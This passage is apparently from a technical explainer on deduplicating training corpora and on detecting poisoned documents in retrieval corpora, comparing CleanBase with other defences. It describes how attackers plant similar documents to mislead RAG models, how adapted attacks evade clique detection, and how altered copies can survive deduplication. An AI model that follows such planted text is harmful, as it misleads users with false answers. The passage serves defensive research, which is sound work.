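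Dividing a graph is also harder when it doesn't fit in memory and the program has to assign documents to parts as they arrive. Chhabra tested this by dividing a large web graph into 16 parts. HeiStream cut 31.5 million edges when the pages arrived in their original order and 211 million when they arrived in random order. BuffCut, which holds pages back until it has seen more of their neighbours and then assigns them in batches, cut 46.7 million in random order. Shuffling a corpus before dividing it could therefore break up many more groups.

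However, a low total doesn't guarantee that any particular group stays together. Splitting five planted pages into groups of one and four cuts only four of the edges between them, which is negligible in a total of 46.7 million. The program therefore has to check the edges between parts even when the division looks good.

Sampling documents to choose settings such as γ can also favour large groups. Lauren and colleagues recommend listing the components and sampling from that list, so that each has the same chance of selection. They advise against picking random nodes and including their components, because any one draw is 500 times as likely to select a component with 1,000 nodes as one with two. Picking random edges breaks up the groups. If a few components are extremely large, removing the weakest edges before sampling keeps the sample manageable.

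## What should be done with a group of duplicates once it is found?

Most pipelines keep one document from each group and delete the rest. The *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent case, in which the developers removed exact copies and then near-duplicates found with MinHash. This policy saves the most computation, but it discards the size of the group and every difference between its members. If clustering has merged unrelated documents, the policy deletes all but one of them too.

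### One group of 10,000 copies

Suppose a corpus holds one million documents of equal length, of which 10,000 are copies of one page and the rest are unique. In a single pass through the corpus, 1% of a model's training is on that page. The table shows how this share changes under different policies for handling the copies.

| Policy | Copies in training | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the group alone | 10,000 | 1% |
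| Keep one copy | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Keep at most four copies | 4 | 0.0004% |
| Keep one copy and repeat it ten times | 10 | 0.001% |
| Delete the whole group | 0 | 0% |

Repeating a copy ten times is an example of weighting by group size. The weight must grow more slowly than the group or stop at a cap, because a weight of 10,000 would restore the original 1%.

Škorić and Palma delete whole groups because a set of template-generated articles has no good original to save. For ordinary copying, the same policy would delete the original along with the copies, so anyone could remove a page from the corpus by publishing enough copies of it.

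A pipeline can also record the groups and delete nothing. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, has a setting that keeps every duplicate and labels it with its group's number and size. The page still takes up 1% of training until someone acts on the labels, but the duplicates and their labels remain available for other uses, such as a search for planted pages.

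Human review is practical only for the largest groups. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched C4, a web corpus of 360 million documents, and found 1.8 million groups of only two documents and 280 groups of more than 5,000, the largest with 250,933. One person could review the 280 large groups in about three working days at five minutes each, but the pairs would take 30,000 hours even at one minute each.

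### What repeated text does to a model

Lee and colleagues gave the standard argument for deduplication. When their models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of the tokens belonged to passages memorized from the training data. Deduplicating the data first cut this rate tenfold. It also made the datasets up to 19% smaller without making the models worse at predicting new text. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations had appeared 61,036 times in the C4 dataset, even though its creators had already removed duplicates.

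The rate at which a model reproduces a training passage rises faster than the number of copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each passage occurred in the training data and how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters reproduced it. A passage that occurred ten times was reproduced about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. However, only about one in 1,000 of the 100-character passages that a model generated was copied from the training data, and the models almost never reproduced text that occurred there only once.

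Kandpal and colleagues also compared a model trained on C4 with one trained on a deduplicated version of C4. The second model emitted about 20 times less of its training text. The deduplication removed repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, wherever they occurred. Removing only whole documents may achieve less, because two otherwise different pages can share a paragraph. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) also found less memorization after deduplication, but notes that no method catches every copy at this scale, and that different reasonable definitions of a duplicate leave different copies behind.

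More recent work mostly confirms these findings. *FictionalQA* (2025), which reviews the literature, calls the link between repetition and memorization the best-supported result in the field, and reports that larger models memorize more and need fewer repeats. A 2022 result from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters may therefore understate the effect in today's much larger models. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another review, describes evidence that a model can piece together a memory from texts that only partly overlap. If so, 10,000 lightly edited copies can have some of the effect of 10,000 identical ones, and a filter for exact copies won't prevent it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) lists as open questions whether the effect differs between kinds of text, such as prose and code, and whether it depends on when the copies appear during training.

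Repetition can also help. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and short children's stories. Repeating the stories made the models better at predicting new stories, but the models also memorized the repeated ones. The paper's training method, which tries to isolate memorized text inside the network, closed at least half of the gap between performance on repeated and new stories while keeping most of the improvement on new stories. Deduplication may therefore not be the only way to limit memorization, although the experiments were small, with one to two billion tokens of training data.

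The useful number of repeats depends on the data. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites the developers of SmolLM2, a small open model, who saw gains level off after about ten passes over their mathematics data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models with 146 million parameters did best after 59 passes over a tiny corpus of 100 million tokens. Deduplicating the corpus first did not change the best number of passes. But repeating a whole corpus keeps its documents in the same proportions, while a group of 10,000 copies distorts them.

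### Deduplicating within or across web snapshots

Common Crawl, the usual source of web text for language models, publishes a separate snapshot of the web from each new crawl. A pipeline can look for duplicates within each snapshot or across all of them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) compares the two approaches on 96 snapshots from 2013 to 2024. For each version of the data in this comparison, the researchers trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on a set of standard tests.

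The researchers first worked backwards from the newest snapshot and removed any document that matched one they had already kept. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left four trillion tokens. Models trained on the result scored little better than models trained without any deduplication. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens, and scores rose to match those of models trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier web corpus with a good reputation.

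To find out why, they trained models on two parts of one snapshot from 2013. The first was the roughly 31 billion tokens that had survived the global search. The second was 171 billion tokens from the text that the search had deleted, after deduplication within the snapshot. The models trained on the deleted text did better. When they read samples, they found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages in the surviving text.

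Suppose a good encyclopedia page stays online through all 96 snapshots, while a page of advertising appears in one and then vanishes. Before global deduplication, the corpus contains 96 copies of the first page and one of the second. Afterwards it has one of each, so short-lived pages make up a much larger share of the corpus. Recrawls seem to account for much of the repetition. When the FineWeb researchers kept only one document per web address from the 20 trillion tokens, they lost 71.5% of the text. The size of a duplicate group in such a corpus therefore depends on how long a page has been online as well as how many people copied it.

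Keeping one document per address also lowered the scores, as did three ways of removing repeated lines. The researchers suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups with hundreds of thousands of documents, and that reducing groups of fewer than about 100 can do harm. Their experiments are consistent with this but don't isolate group size as the cause.

Splitting a corpus at random has a similar effect, and many pipelines do it simply because the whole corpus is too large to process at once. If a program scatters a group of g documents over s parts and keeps one copy in each part that contains any, the expected number of survivors is

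s × (1 − (1 − 1/s)^g)

The table gives this number for ten parts and for 32, assuming that the program finds every duplicate within a part.

| Documents in group | Survivors with 10 parts | Survivors with 32 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32 |

Random splitting shrinks large groups to almost nothing, while most pairs survive. It therefore happens to give roughly the result that the FineWeb researchers recommend.

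*Zyda-2* (2024), a collection assembled from several earlier ones, describes a global search for duplicates in DCLM, a filtered web corpus that its creators had deduplicated in ten parts. The search still found one group of almost a million documents, apparently advertisements. Deduplicating in ten parts should have left at most ten copies of each document, so the splitting can't explain a group that large. The two teams' methods must have identified different documents as duplicates. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that its eight largest groups each contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and that some of these groups consisted of shop pages from many sites that shared a block of standard text.

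### Does a large group mean a good page?

The FineWeb result suggests that a document with many copies may be better than average. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues tested this in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025). They chose 138 billion tokens from DCLM's 3.8 trillion in different ways and trained a seven-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table shows the average score on 22 tasks and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects on which guessing gives about 25%.

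| How they chose the documents | 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each duplicate group as a whole | 34.1 | 25.1 |
| Deduplicate globally, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5 |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Take one copy of each document with seven or more | 45.8 | 40.0 |
| Take one copy of the best documents by quality score and number of copies | 46.1 | 46.0 |

Keeping whole groups did worst, so a training set full of duplicates is clearly harmful. But random sampling beat global deduplication, even though both selections contained few duplicates. The difference lies in which documents they favour. Random sampling keeps 3.6% of DCLM, so a unique document has a 3.6% chance of selection, while a document with ten copies has a 31% chance that at least one is selected. After global deduplication, both have the same chance. (Random sampling gives little protection against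 huge groups, though. It would keep about 360 of 10,000 copies.)

The size of the advantage is uncertain. A different deduplication program raised the second row to 43.6 on the 22 tasks. When 12-billion-parameter models were compared using that program, random sampling led by 1.7 points on the tasks and by 1.5 on MMLU, far below the 13.7-point MMLU gap in the table. The smaller models were probably near the point where MMLU scores first rise above guessing, which can exaggerate differences. Fang and colleagues also suggest that deduplication becomes more valuable when a model passes over the data many times, but their results support this only weakly. After ten passes, the deduplicated data was ahead by half a point on the tasks but behind by 1.5 on MMLU.

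Keeping a capped number of near-duplicates may work better than repeating a single copy. Fang and colleagues took documents with at least 21 copies and trained one model on up to four near-duplicate versions of each, and another on a single version repeated four times. The first model scored 37.4 on MMLU and the second 32.4. The small differences between versions might make repetition more useful, but the researchers call these experiments initial and say the question needs more work.

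A simple policy is to give larger groups more weight. *FineWeb2* reports that an earlier corpus, TxT360, did this with weights set by hand. It repeated documents from small groups three or five times, those from groups of 101 to 1,000 eight times, and those from larger groups ten times. *FineWeb2* argues that the largest groups are usually of poor quality and should get fewer repeats. For each group size, it estimates quality from the share of documents removed by its own filters, which target signs of spam or broken formatting. In French, this share was high for unique documents, lower for documents with a moderate number of copies, and high again for the most copied ones. Most other languages tested showed the same U-shape.

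They turned these removal rates into weights. The group size with the lowest rate gets a weight of 10, every size with a rate above the corpus average gets 1, and the rest fall in between. If the average is 60% and the lowest rate is 40%, a group size with a rate of 50% is halfway between them and gets 5.5. The page with 10,000 copies would probably get 1, compared with 10 under the TxT360 scheme. In their tests, deduplication alone helped some languages much more than others. Adding the weights generally raised scores, including in languages where deduplication had helped little. *Fine PT-PT Web* offers weights that increase with group size up to a cap, because its creators also treat very large groups as a sign of spam or boilerplate.

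*Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, treats removing duplicates and deciding what to repeat as separate steps. The researchers started with 38.7 billion web documents. Removing exact copies from the whole corpus left 12.8 billion, and a MinHash search in 32 parts reduced this to 9.8 billion. They then cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which removed 14% of the remaining text and left 9.7 billion documents. The researchers acknowledge that removing duplicates discards any information about quality that the number of copies provides.

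The researchers reintroduced repetition based on a classifier's score of each document's quality. Within each of 24 topics, the best documents could appear up to seven times, and the worst were left out. In a separate experiment, the researchers needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of one trillion. Repeating the top 5% and filling the remaining space with single copies worked better than taking the best quarter once. This supports repeating good documents, but it doesn't show that removing exact copies globally was better than removing them within each snapshot.

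Under the Olmo 3 policy, 10,000 identical copies become one document, which then appears between zero and seven times. If the copies all differ slightly, up to 32 can remain, one in each part, and at the maximum weight those 32 would appear 224 times in total.

These weights can also make a model reproduce more of its training text, which benchmark scores don't measure. A weight of 10 makes a document occur ten times, and Kandpal and colleagues saw a thousandfold increase in reproduction at that number of occurrences. That may be welcome for an encyclopedia article, but not for a page with somebody's medical history. A pipeline could exclude documents with personal information before it applies any weights.

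### Semantic deduplication

SemDeDup (Abbas et al., 2023) uses embeddings to find the reworded documents that MinHash misses. It first divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters using k-means, which places a centre for each cluster, assigns every document to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its documents, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. SemDeDup then compares every pair of documents in each cluster and removes those that are within a fixed distance of another document.

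Clustering makes the comparison practical because the program compares documents only within each cluster. If one million documents fall into 1,000 equal clusters, each cluster has 499,500 pairs. The program then makes about 500 million comparisons, a thousandth of the number needed for the whole corpus. Real clusters vary in size, and the largest ones account for most of the comparisons.

Comparing documents only within clusters saves work, but it misses similar pairs that lie on either side of a border between clusters. Suppose two centres are 10 units apart, with the border halfway between them. On the line from one centre to the other, documents at 4.9 and 5.1 are only 0.2 units apart, but the program never compares them because they belong to different clusters. It does compare documents at 0.5 and 4.9, which are much less similar. Identical documents have identical vectors, so they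 always land in the same cluster. The missed pairs are near-duplicates and reworded texts, which semantic deduplication is supposed to catch.

Using fewer clusters reduces the number of borders but makes the comparison slower. A program can also compare documents near a border with those in the neighbouring cluster, or repeat the process with different starting centres. If two runs each separate 10% of similar pairs and their errors are independent, 1% of similar pairs would be separated in both.

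There is less evidence about how well the method works for language models than there is for MinHash. *ManufactuBERT* gives only the combined reduction from MinHash and SemDeDup, so SemDeDup's own contribution is unclear. CuraWeb did not measure how many of its embedding matches were wrong.

Semantic deduplication can discard useful information because similar embeddings don't guarantee the same content. In the NEWS-COPY experiment, nearly all the embedding model's false matches were different articles about the same story. If three newspapers independently report that a helmet failed its safety test, semantic deduplication may keep only one report, which removes the evidence that the three agreed. An article saying that the helmet passed might also have a similar embedding, in which case only one side of the disagreement would remain.

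### Which copy survives

Which copy a program keeps matters only if the copies differ, because the choice then determines what text the model reads. Pipelines use several rules to choose a copy, none of which is based on whether the text is true.

| Rule | Where described | What lets an altered copy survive |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a random copy | *The FineWeb Datasets* | Luck, in proportion to its share of the group |
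| Keep the lowest document number | Son and colleagues | An early position in the files |
| Keep the first to arrive | Khan and colleagues | Reaching the program before the others |
| Keep the most recent crawl | *Olmo 3* | A later crawl date than the others |

Suppose 9,999 websites carry the same 500-word notice that a bicycle helmet passed its safety test. An attacker publishes the notice on one more site and changes "passed" to "failed". The two versions have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.99, so MinHash puts all 10,000 pages in one group. Before deduplication, one copy in 10,000 contains the false claim. If the pipeline keeps the most recent copy and the crawler reached the attacker's page last, only the false version remains.

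Keeping the newest copy makes sense when websites correct their mistakes, but it also lets an attacker replace any number of honest copies by publishing or editing a single page after them and having a crawler visit it. Keeping the first copy the program reads protects a long-established notice better, if the program reads the oldest crawl first. If it starts with the newest snapshot, as the FineWeb researchers did in their global test, the first copy it reads is also the most recent.

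Random choice offers less protection when a pipeline removes exact copies first, as many do. Without that step, the altered page has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being kept. Removing exact copies reduces the 9,999 identical notices to one, which leaves a group of two for the MinHash stage and gives the false version a 50% chance of surviving. If the honest sites had added their own headers and footers, so that 50 distinct versions remained, its chance would be 1 in 51, or about 2%, still roughly 200 times higher than without the exact-copy step.

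A pipeline can reduce this risk by passing the number of exact copies of each version to the next stage. Choosing at random, weighted by those numbers, brings the attacker's chance back to 1 in 10,000, and choosing the version with the most copies would reduce it to zero in this example. A program could also compare the versions sentence by sentence and flag a group when one copy contradicts the rest. These methods work less well in small groups. If only three sites carry the honest notice, an attacker with four sites has the majority.

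A single altered page may have little influence on a model trained on a million documents, but weighting can increase that influence. If the altered page is the one kept from a group of 10,000, and the pipeline repeats it ten times to reflect the group's size, it gets extra weight from the 9,999 unaltered pages it replaced. Quality scores don't solve the problem, because a classifier will give almost the same score to two pages that differ by one word.

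## Can similarity graphs find poisoned documents in a retrieval corpus?

A similarity graph can find most poisoned documents in a retrieval corpus if the attacker planted at least three similar ones for each question. CleanBase, Jin and colleagues' method for doing this, missed 6.6% of planted documents on average in tests on six corpora. But in a corpus of 2.7 million documents, it flagged about 100 harmless documents for each planted one it found.

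### Why attackers plant several documents

A retriever passes only a few documents to the model, five in CleanBase's tests. A single planted document leaves up to four places for pages with the correct answer, but five may fill every place. In the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, planted documents made up 95.9% of what an undefended system retrieved for the target questions.

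The attack succeeded more often when more poisoned documents were planted. On FiQA, a collection of financial texts, reducing the number from five per question to two lowered the attack success rate from 42% to 29%. In *SeCon-RAG*, Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested an undefended system at two levels of poisoning, which they call 20% and 100%. With GPT-4o answering questions from HotpotQA, a test set based on Wikipedia, the attack succeeded 30.5% of the time at the lower level and 81.8% at the higher one.

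Documents that all support the same false answer to a question tend to have similar embeddings. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the search results for 900 attacked questions, using three attacks and three corpora. For 896 of them, the planted documents were closer on average to one another than to the harmless results. For black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, another Wikipedia corpus, the average distance was 0.38 between planted documents and 0.68 between harmless ones. If the vectors have length 1, a distance d corresponds to a cosine of 1 − d²/2, which gives cosines of about 0.93 and 0.77.

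### How CleanBase works

CleanBase searches the whole corpus before anyone asks a question. It needs only the documents and an embedding model, which can differ from the retriever's.

It begins by joining each document to the ten others with the highest cosine similarity, and keeps an edge if either document lists the other. It then samples half the edges, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their similarities, and deletes every edge in the graph that does not exceed

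τ = μ + zσ, with z = 2.5

Finally, CleanBase uses the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm to find every clique of three or more documents, then flags and deletes all the documents in those cliques.

If the edges had a mean similarity of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08, τ would be 0.80. At that cut-off, the toy corpus has two cliques, the planted pages and the press releases, and CleanBase would flag both.

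Because the cut-off adapts to each corpus, some edges will usually exceed it even in a corpus with no planted documents. If the similarities were normally distributed, about 0.6% of edges would exceed the cut-off of μ + 2.5σ. Jin and colleagues support the normal distribution with a plot of randomly chosen pairs. But the graph's edges connect nearest neighbours, which are unusually similar, so their scores may have a different distribution.

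### What the error bounds assume

Jin and colleagues derive an upper bound for each error rate. Let n be the number of harmless documents, and suppose the attacker plants m documents for each of t targets. Let p_b be the probability that two documents exceed τ when they were not planted for the same target. The bound on the false positive rate is

FPR ≤ 1 − (1 − p_b)^(k(k−1)/2) + e^λ(k − 1)λ + C(n + mt − 1, k) p_b^k + O(p_b²), with λ = mtp_b

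The first term covers harmless documents whose neighbours are all harmless. Such a document joins a clique if any two of its k neighbours share an edge, and ten neighbours form 45 pairs. The λ term covers harmless documents with planted neighbours. The C term covers documents with a full list of k neighbours above the cut-off, where C is the number of ways to choose k documents from all the others.

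On a large corpus, this last part can make the bound useless. For Natural Questions, with 2,681,468 harmless documents, 500 planted ones and k = 10, it exceeds 1 once p_b is above about 1.7 in a million. If p_b is one in a million, the whole bound is about 1%.

The proof also assumes that the similarities of different pairs are independent, but in real documents they are correlated. If two news reports both closely resemble a third, they probably resemble each other, so natural groups of documents form cliques far more often than they would if edges were independent. The actual false positive rate can therefore exceed the bound.

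For the false negative rate, the bound requires at least three planted documents per target:

FNR ≤ 1 − [1 − exp(−(n + mt − m) KL(α|p_b))]^6 × (1 − F_m(τ))³

Here F_m(τ) is the share of pairs planted for the same target that do not exceed the cut-off. CleanBase finds a planted document if it forms a triangle with two others from its group, and all three edges must exceed τ, which is why the last factor is cubed. The square bracket allows for other documents crowding planted ones out of each other's lists of ten. It uses

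α = (k − m + 2)/(n + mt − m)

KL(α|p_b) = α ln(α/p_b) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − p_b))

When crowding is negligible, the bracketed term is close to 1. If 95% of the planted pairs exceed the cut-off, the bound is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If only 80% do, the bound is 49%.

A defender can't calculate this bound in advance, because F_m depends on documents that the attacker hasn't written yet. Both proofs also assume mutual edges, but CleanBase normally keeps an edge even when only one document lists the other. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no provable security against an attacker who adapts to it.

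### Results on six corpora

The test corpora range from 5,183 to 5.4 million documents. Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER come from Wikipedia, FiQA covers finance, ArguAna contains arguments, and SciFact contains scientific texts. Jin and colleagues ran nine attacks on each. The first five in the table give the model explicit instructions, and the other four target RAG systems specifically.

The table compares CleanBase with two trained detectors, Meta's PromptGuard classifier and DataSentinel, which each examine one document at a time. All figures are percentages averaged over the six corpora.

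| Attack | Missed by CleanBase | Missed by PromptGuard | Missed by DataSentinel | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.5 | 6.3 |
| Context Ignoring | 0.3 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 84.8 | 5.2 |
| Fake Completion | 0.8 | 0.1 | 25.8 | 75.2 | 7.0 |
| Combined Attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 | 77.3 | 5.7 |
| Mixed Attack | 2.0 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 82.0 | 8.2 |
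| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 34.2 | 44.8 | 97.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 5.7 | 35.6 | 98.4 | 52.7 | 8.3 |
| GASLITEing | 0.0 | 3.8 | 52.0 | 74.2 | 0.0 |
| Phantom | 16.5 | 29.4 | 99.2 | 40.2 | 11.5 |

CleanBase wrongly flagged an average of 1.9% of harmless documents under eight of the attacks and 1.6% under Phantom. PromptGuard wrongly flagged 27.9% and DataSentinel 0.4%. PromptGuard caught almost every document with an explicit instruction but missed many of the poisoned documents written for RAG systems, which can mislead a model without instructing it. CleanBase is less affected by the lack of instructions because it doesn't look for them.

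CleanBase reduced the average success rate of the nine attacks from about 70% to 9%. Some of the remaining 9% is probably ordinary error. After CleanBase removed the Naive Attack's documents, none appeared in the search results, but the model still gave the attacker's answer 6.3% of the time.

The average also obscures one clear failure, against white-box PoisonedRAG. In this attack, the attacker has full access to the retriever and fits each document to the question separately, so the documents needn't resemble one another closely. On Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 72.6% of the poisoned documents, and attack success fell only from 91% to 73%.

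### Usefulness and running time

Jin and colleagues' TrustRAG works after retrieval. For each question, it clusters the retrieved documents with k-means and removes suspicious ones, then uses the language model's own knowledge to remove conflicting information. The next table compares it with CleanBase and PromptGuard. The middle column gives the share of ordinary questions for which the retriever still found at least one relevant document.

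| Defence | Average attack success | Relevant document found | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 66.0% | none |
| CleanBase | 9.1% | 65.7% | 1 minute for FiQA, once |
| PromptGuard | 10.1% | 60.3% | 13 minutes for FiQA, once |
| TrustRAG | 9.0% | 55.4% | about 11.5 seconds per question |

DataSentinel took 614 minutes to process FiQA's 57,638 documents and left an average attack success rate of 42.6%. It was too slow to run on the three Wikipedia corpora, so the researchers estimated its false positive rate there from samples of 5,000 documents.

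CleanBase and TrustRAG therefore gave about the same protection, but TrustRAG discarded more relevant documents and slowed down every answer. TrustRAG's protection also did not always come from its clustering. Under the Naive Attack, planted documents still made up 79.4% of the results after its filter, but the attack succeeded only 9.2% of the time, presumably mainly because TrustRAG also checks the documents against the model's own knowledge.

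### Which choices matter

Deleting weak edges is essential. When Jin and colleagues skipped this step, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of harmless documents in Natural Questions and 99.7% in FiQA, because with ten neighbours each, almost every document has two neighbours that are also joined to each other.

The nearest-neighbour step also matters. A version without it joined all document pairs above a cut-off of six standard deviations and wrongly flagged about 26% of the documents in FiQA. On Natural Questions, its graph had 2.34 billion edges, too many for a clique search.

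Mutual edges did not help overall, although they looked promising in theory for separating distinct groups. They lowered the average false positive rate from 1.9% to 1.5% but raised the average false negative rate from 6.6% to 13.4%. The false negative rate rose from 16.5% to 44.6% for Phantom and stayed at 34.2% for white-box PoisonedRAG.

Searching for the densest subgraph, the set of documents with the most edges per document, also missed more poisoned documents than searching for cliques. On Natural Questions, it missed 16.6% of black-box PoisonedRAG documents, compared with 9.6% for cliques. Ranking by edges per document can place a large, loose group above a small clique. A clique of five documents has ten edges, or two per document, while a group of 200 documents with six neighbours each inside the group has three per document.

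The number of planted documents that escaped also depended heavily on how CleanBase measured similarity. The table shows results for black-box PoisonedRAG with three embedding models.

| Embedding model | Natural Questions: wrongly flagged | Natural Questions: missed | FiQA: wrongly flagged | FiQA: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-msmarco (default) | 1.8% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Contriever | 2.6% | 41.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
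| ANCE | 0.6% | 92.6% | 0.3% | 25.8% |

This attack doesn't use the retriever, so changing the embedding model didn't change the planted texts, only how the detector represented them. The similarity formula mattered at least as much as the embedding model. With the default model, replacing cosine similarity with the dot product, which also depends on vector length, raised the share of planted texts missed to 91.4% on Natural Questions and 86.2% on FiQA.

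A defender who doesn't know which documents were planted would have trouble noticing such a failure. CleanBase flagged the fewest documents with ANCE, which could suggest a clean corpus or a precise detector. The defender could expose the problem by inserting harmless test groups and checking whether CleanBase finds them, at least for attacks that resemble those groups.

In tests on FiQA, raising the number of neighbours (k) reduced misses but increased false alarms, and raising the cut-off (z) had the opposite effect.

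### How many flagged documents are poisoned?

CleanBase's false positive rate of 1.8% means about 48,000 false alarms on Natural Questions, which has 2,681,468 harmless documents. The attacker planted five poisoned documents for each of 100 questions, and CleanBase found about 452 of these 500. Fewer than 1% of the documents it flagged were therefore poisoned.

The same calculation for black-box PoisonedRAG on all six corpora, assuming 500 planted documents in each, shows that precision depends strongly on corpus size.

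| Corpus | Harmless documents | False positive rate | False alarms | Planted documents found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 99% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 1.1% | 95 | 470 | 83% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.8% | 461 | 478 | 51% |
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.8% | 48,266 | 452 | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.0% | 209,333 | 495 | 0.2% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 3.4% | 184,163 | 435 | 0.2% |

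The 500 planted documents would make up almost 9% of the SciFact corpus, which makes them unusually easy to detect precisely. CleanBase would need a false positive rate of about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of the measured rate, to reach 50% precision on Natural Questions while still finding 452 planted documents.

Reviewing the flagged documents by connected group would save some work. Each group has at least three documents, so there are at most about 16,200 groups on Natural Questions, and reviewing them at one minute each would take up to 270 hours. Reviewers would also need evidence from outside the graph to decide which groups were planted.

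Combining CleanBase with one of the other detectors doesn't solve the problem. If the program deleted a document only when both detectors flagged it, and their errors were independent, CleanBase and PromptGuard would delete about 17,300 harmless documents and 435 planted ones, a precision of 2.4%. CleanBase and DataSentinel would delete about 340 harmless documents but only four planted ones. A useful second test would have to do much better on documents without explicit instructions. One that caught 90% of planted documents and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones would raise precision to about 46%.

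### Does losing the harmless documents matter?

Jin and colleagues reply that false alarms do little damage because other documents in the corpora contain the same information. The results for ordinary questions partly support this, since CleanBase hardly reduced the share of questions with a relevant document. But those questions may not depend on the deleted documents.

They therefore ran a more direct test. They sampled up to 500 harmless documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard or DataSentinel had flagged, and had GPT-4o-mini write a question about each. They then measured how often the retriever still found the source document and how closely the system's answer matched a reference answer.

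On Natural Questions, the retriever found the source for 94.4% of these questions before cleaning and 92.6% afterwards, while the answer score stayed at 83.7. The unchanged score is weak evidence that CleanBase's deletions are harmless, because most of the sample probably came from PromptGuard, which had flagged 20 times as many documents. The 1.8-point drop means CleanBase had deleted the source for only about nine of the 500 questions.

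The answer score is also an insensitive measure. It is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two answers, multiplied by 100, so a wrong answer on the right subject can still score well. When PromptGuard deleted almost every source in the sample, the score fell by only ten points, to 73.7. At that rate, losing nine sources would lower it by about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance variation.

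The averages over all six corpora are slightly more informative. CleanBase lowered the share of sources found by 8.8 points and the answer score by 0.6, while PromptGuard lowered them by 83.5 and 9.6 points. For each point drop in the share of sources found, the answer score fell by about 0.07 points with CleanBase and 0.11 or 0.12 with PromptGuard. This is consistent with some redundancy among the documents that CleanBase deletes, but the two detectors deleted different documents, so the difference could have other causes.

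Deleting documents because they are similar may also be unsafe. CleanBase flags a document because at least two others resemble it, then deletes those as well. If three newspapers report the same helmet test and their reports form a clique, CleanBase deletes all three. Their information remains in the corpus only if a page outside the clique contains it.

Keeping one document from each group would preserve more harmless content, but it would leave one planted document for each target question. Keeping only one might stop attacks that need a majority of the retrieved documents, but it would not stop an attack that works with a single document.

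### Small groups and dissimilar documents

CleanBase can't detect one or two planted documents by themselves because it needs a clique of three, though it could flag a planted pair by accident if a harmless document closely resembled both. On FiQA, it did not reduce attack success when there were at most two planted documents per question. The two-document attack succeeded 29% of the time, about two thirds as often as the five-document attack did without a defence.

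Planted documents can also escape detection by being less alike. Jin and colleagues tested this with two kinds of attacker. The black-box attacker knew how CleanBase works but not its settings, while the white-box attacker knew everything about CleanBase and the RAG system. The table gives averages over the six corpora.

| Setting | Original attack, no defence | Adapted attack, no defence | Adapted attack, with CleanBase | Adapted documents missed |
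|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 52.7% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 20.3% |
| White-box | 48.8% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 96.1% |

Making documents less alike usually weakened the attack. In the white-box setting on Natural Questions, the attack's success rate without a defence fell from 90% to 60%. But the rate rose slightly on FEVER in both settings, and on HotpotQA in the black-box setting.

The researchers describe this trade-off as evidence that CleanBase is robust. That is reasonable for the black-box attacker, since CleanBase still cut the adapted attack's success by more than half. In the white-box setting, CleanBase had almost no effect on the adapted attack, which kept about three quarters of the original attack's success. The remaining protection came from the success the attacker lost by adapting, and an attacker who knows the system that well may accept that loss.

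### Adding a second filter

SeCon-RAG also clusters the whole corpus but deletes a document only if a second filter agrees. Si and colleagues divide the embeddings with k-means and flag documents according to their similarity to the centre of their cluster. (Their description and their equation conflict. The text says the filter targets documents that lie too close to a centre, while the equation selects those with a similarity at or below the threshold.)

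For the second filter, a language model extracts the people and things a document mentions, its apparent purpose and the relations it describes. These form a small graph of the document's content, not of the corpus. The model compares this graph with those of ten documents the researchers had checked by hand, and flags the document if the similarity is low.

Requiring both filters to flag a document reduces false alarms but increases misses. If one filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless documents and the other 10%, and their errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags only 0.5%. If each catches 90% of planted documents, again independently, the pair catches 81%. The rule also limits the cost of running the language model, which would only need to read documents that the clustering has already flagged.

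K-means is a questionable way to find small groups in a large corpus. If 2.7 million documents are split into 1,000 clusters, the average cluster has 2,700 members, and five planted pages hardly affect its centre. The planted pages may be close to one another but far from the centre, and a test for closeness to the centre would then miss them.

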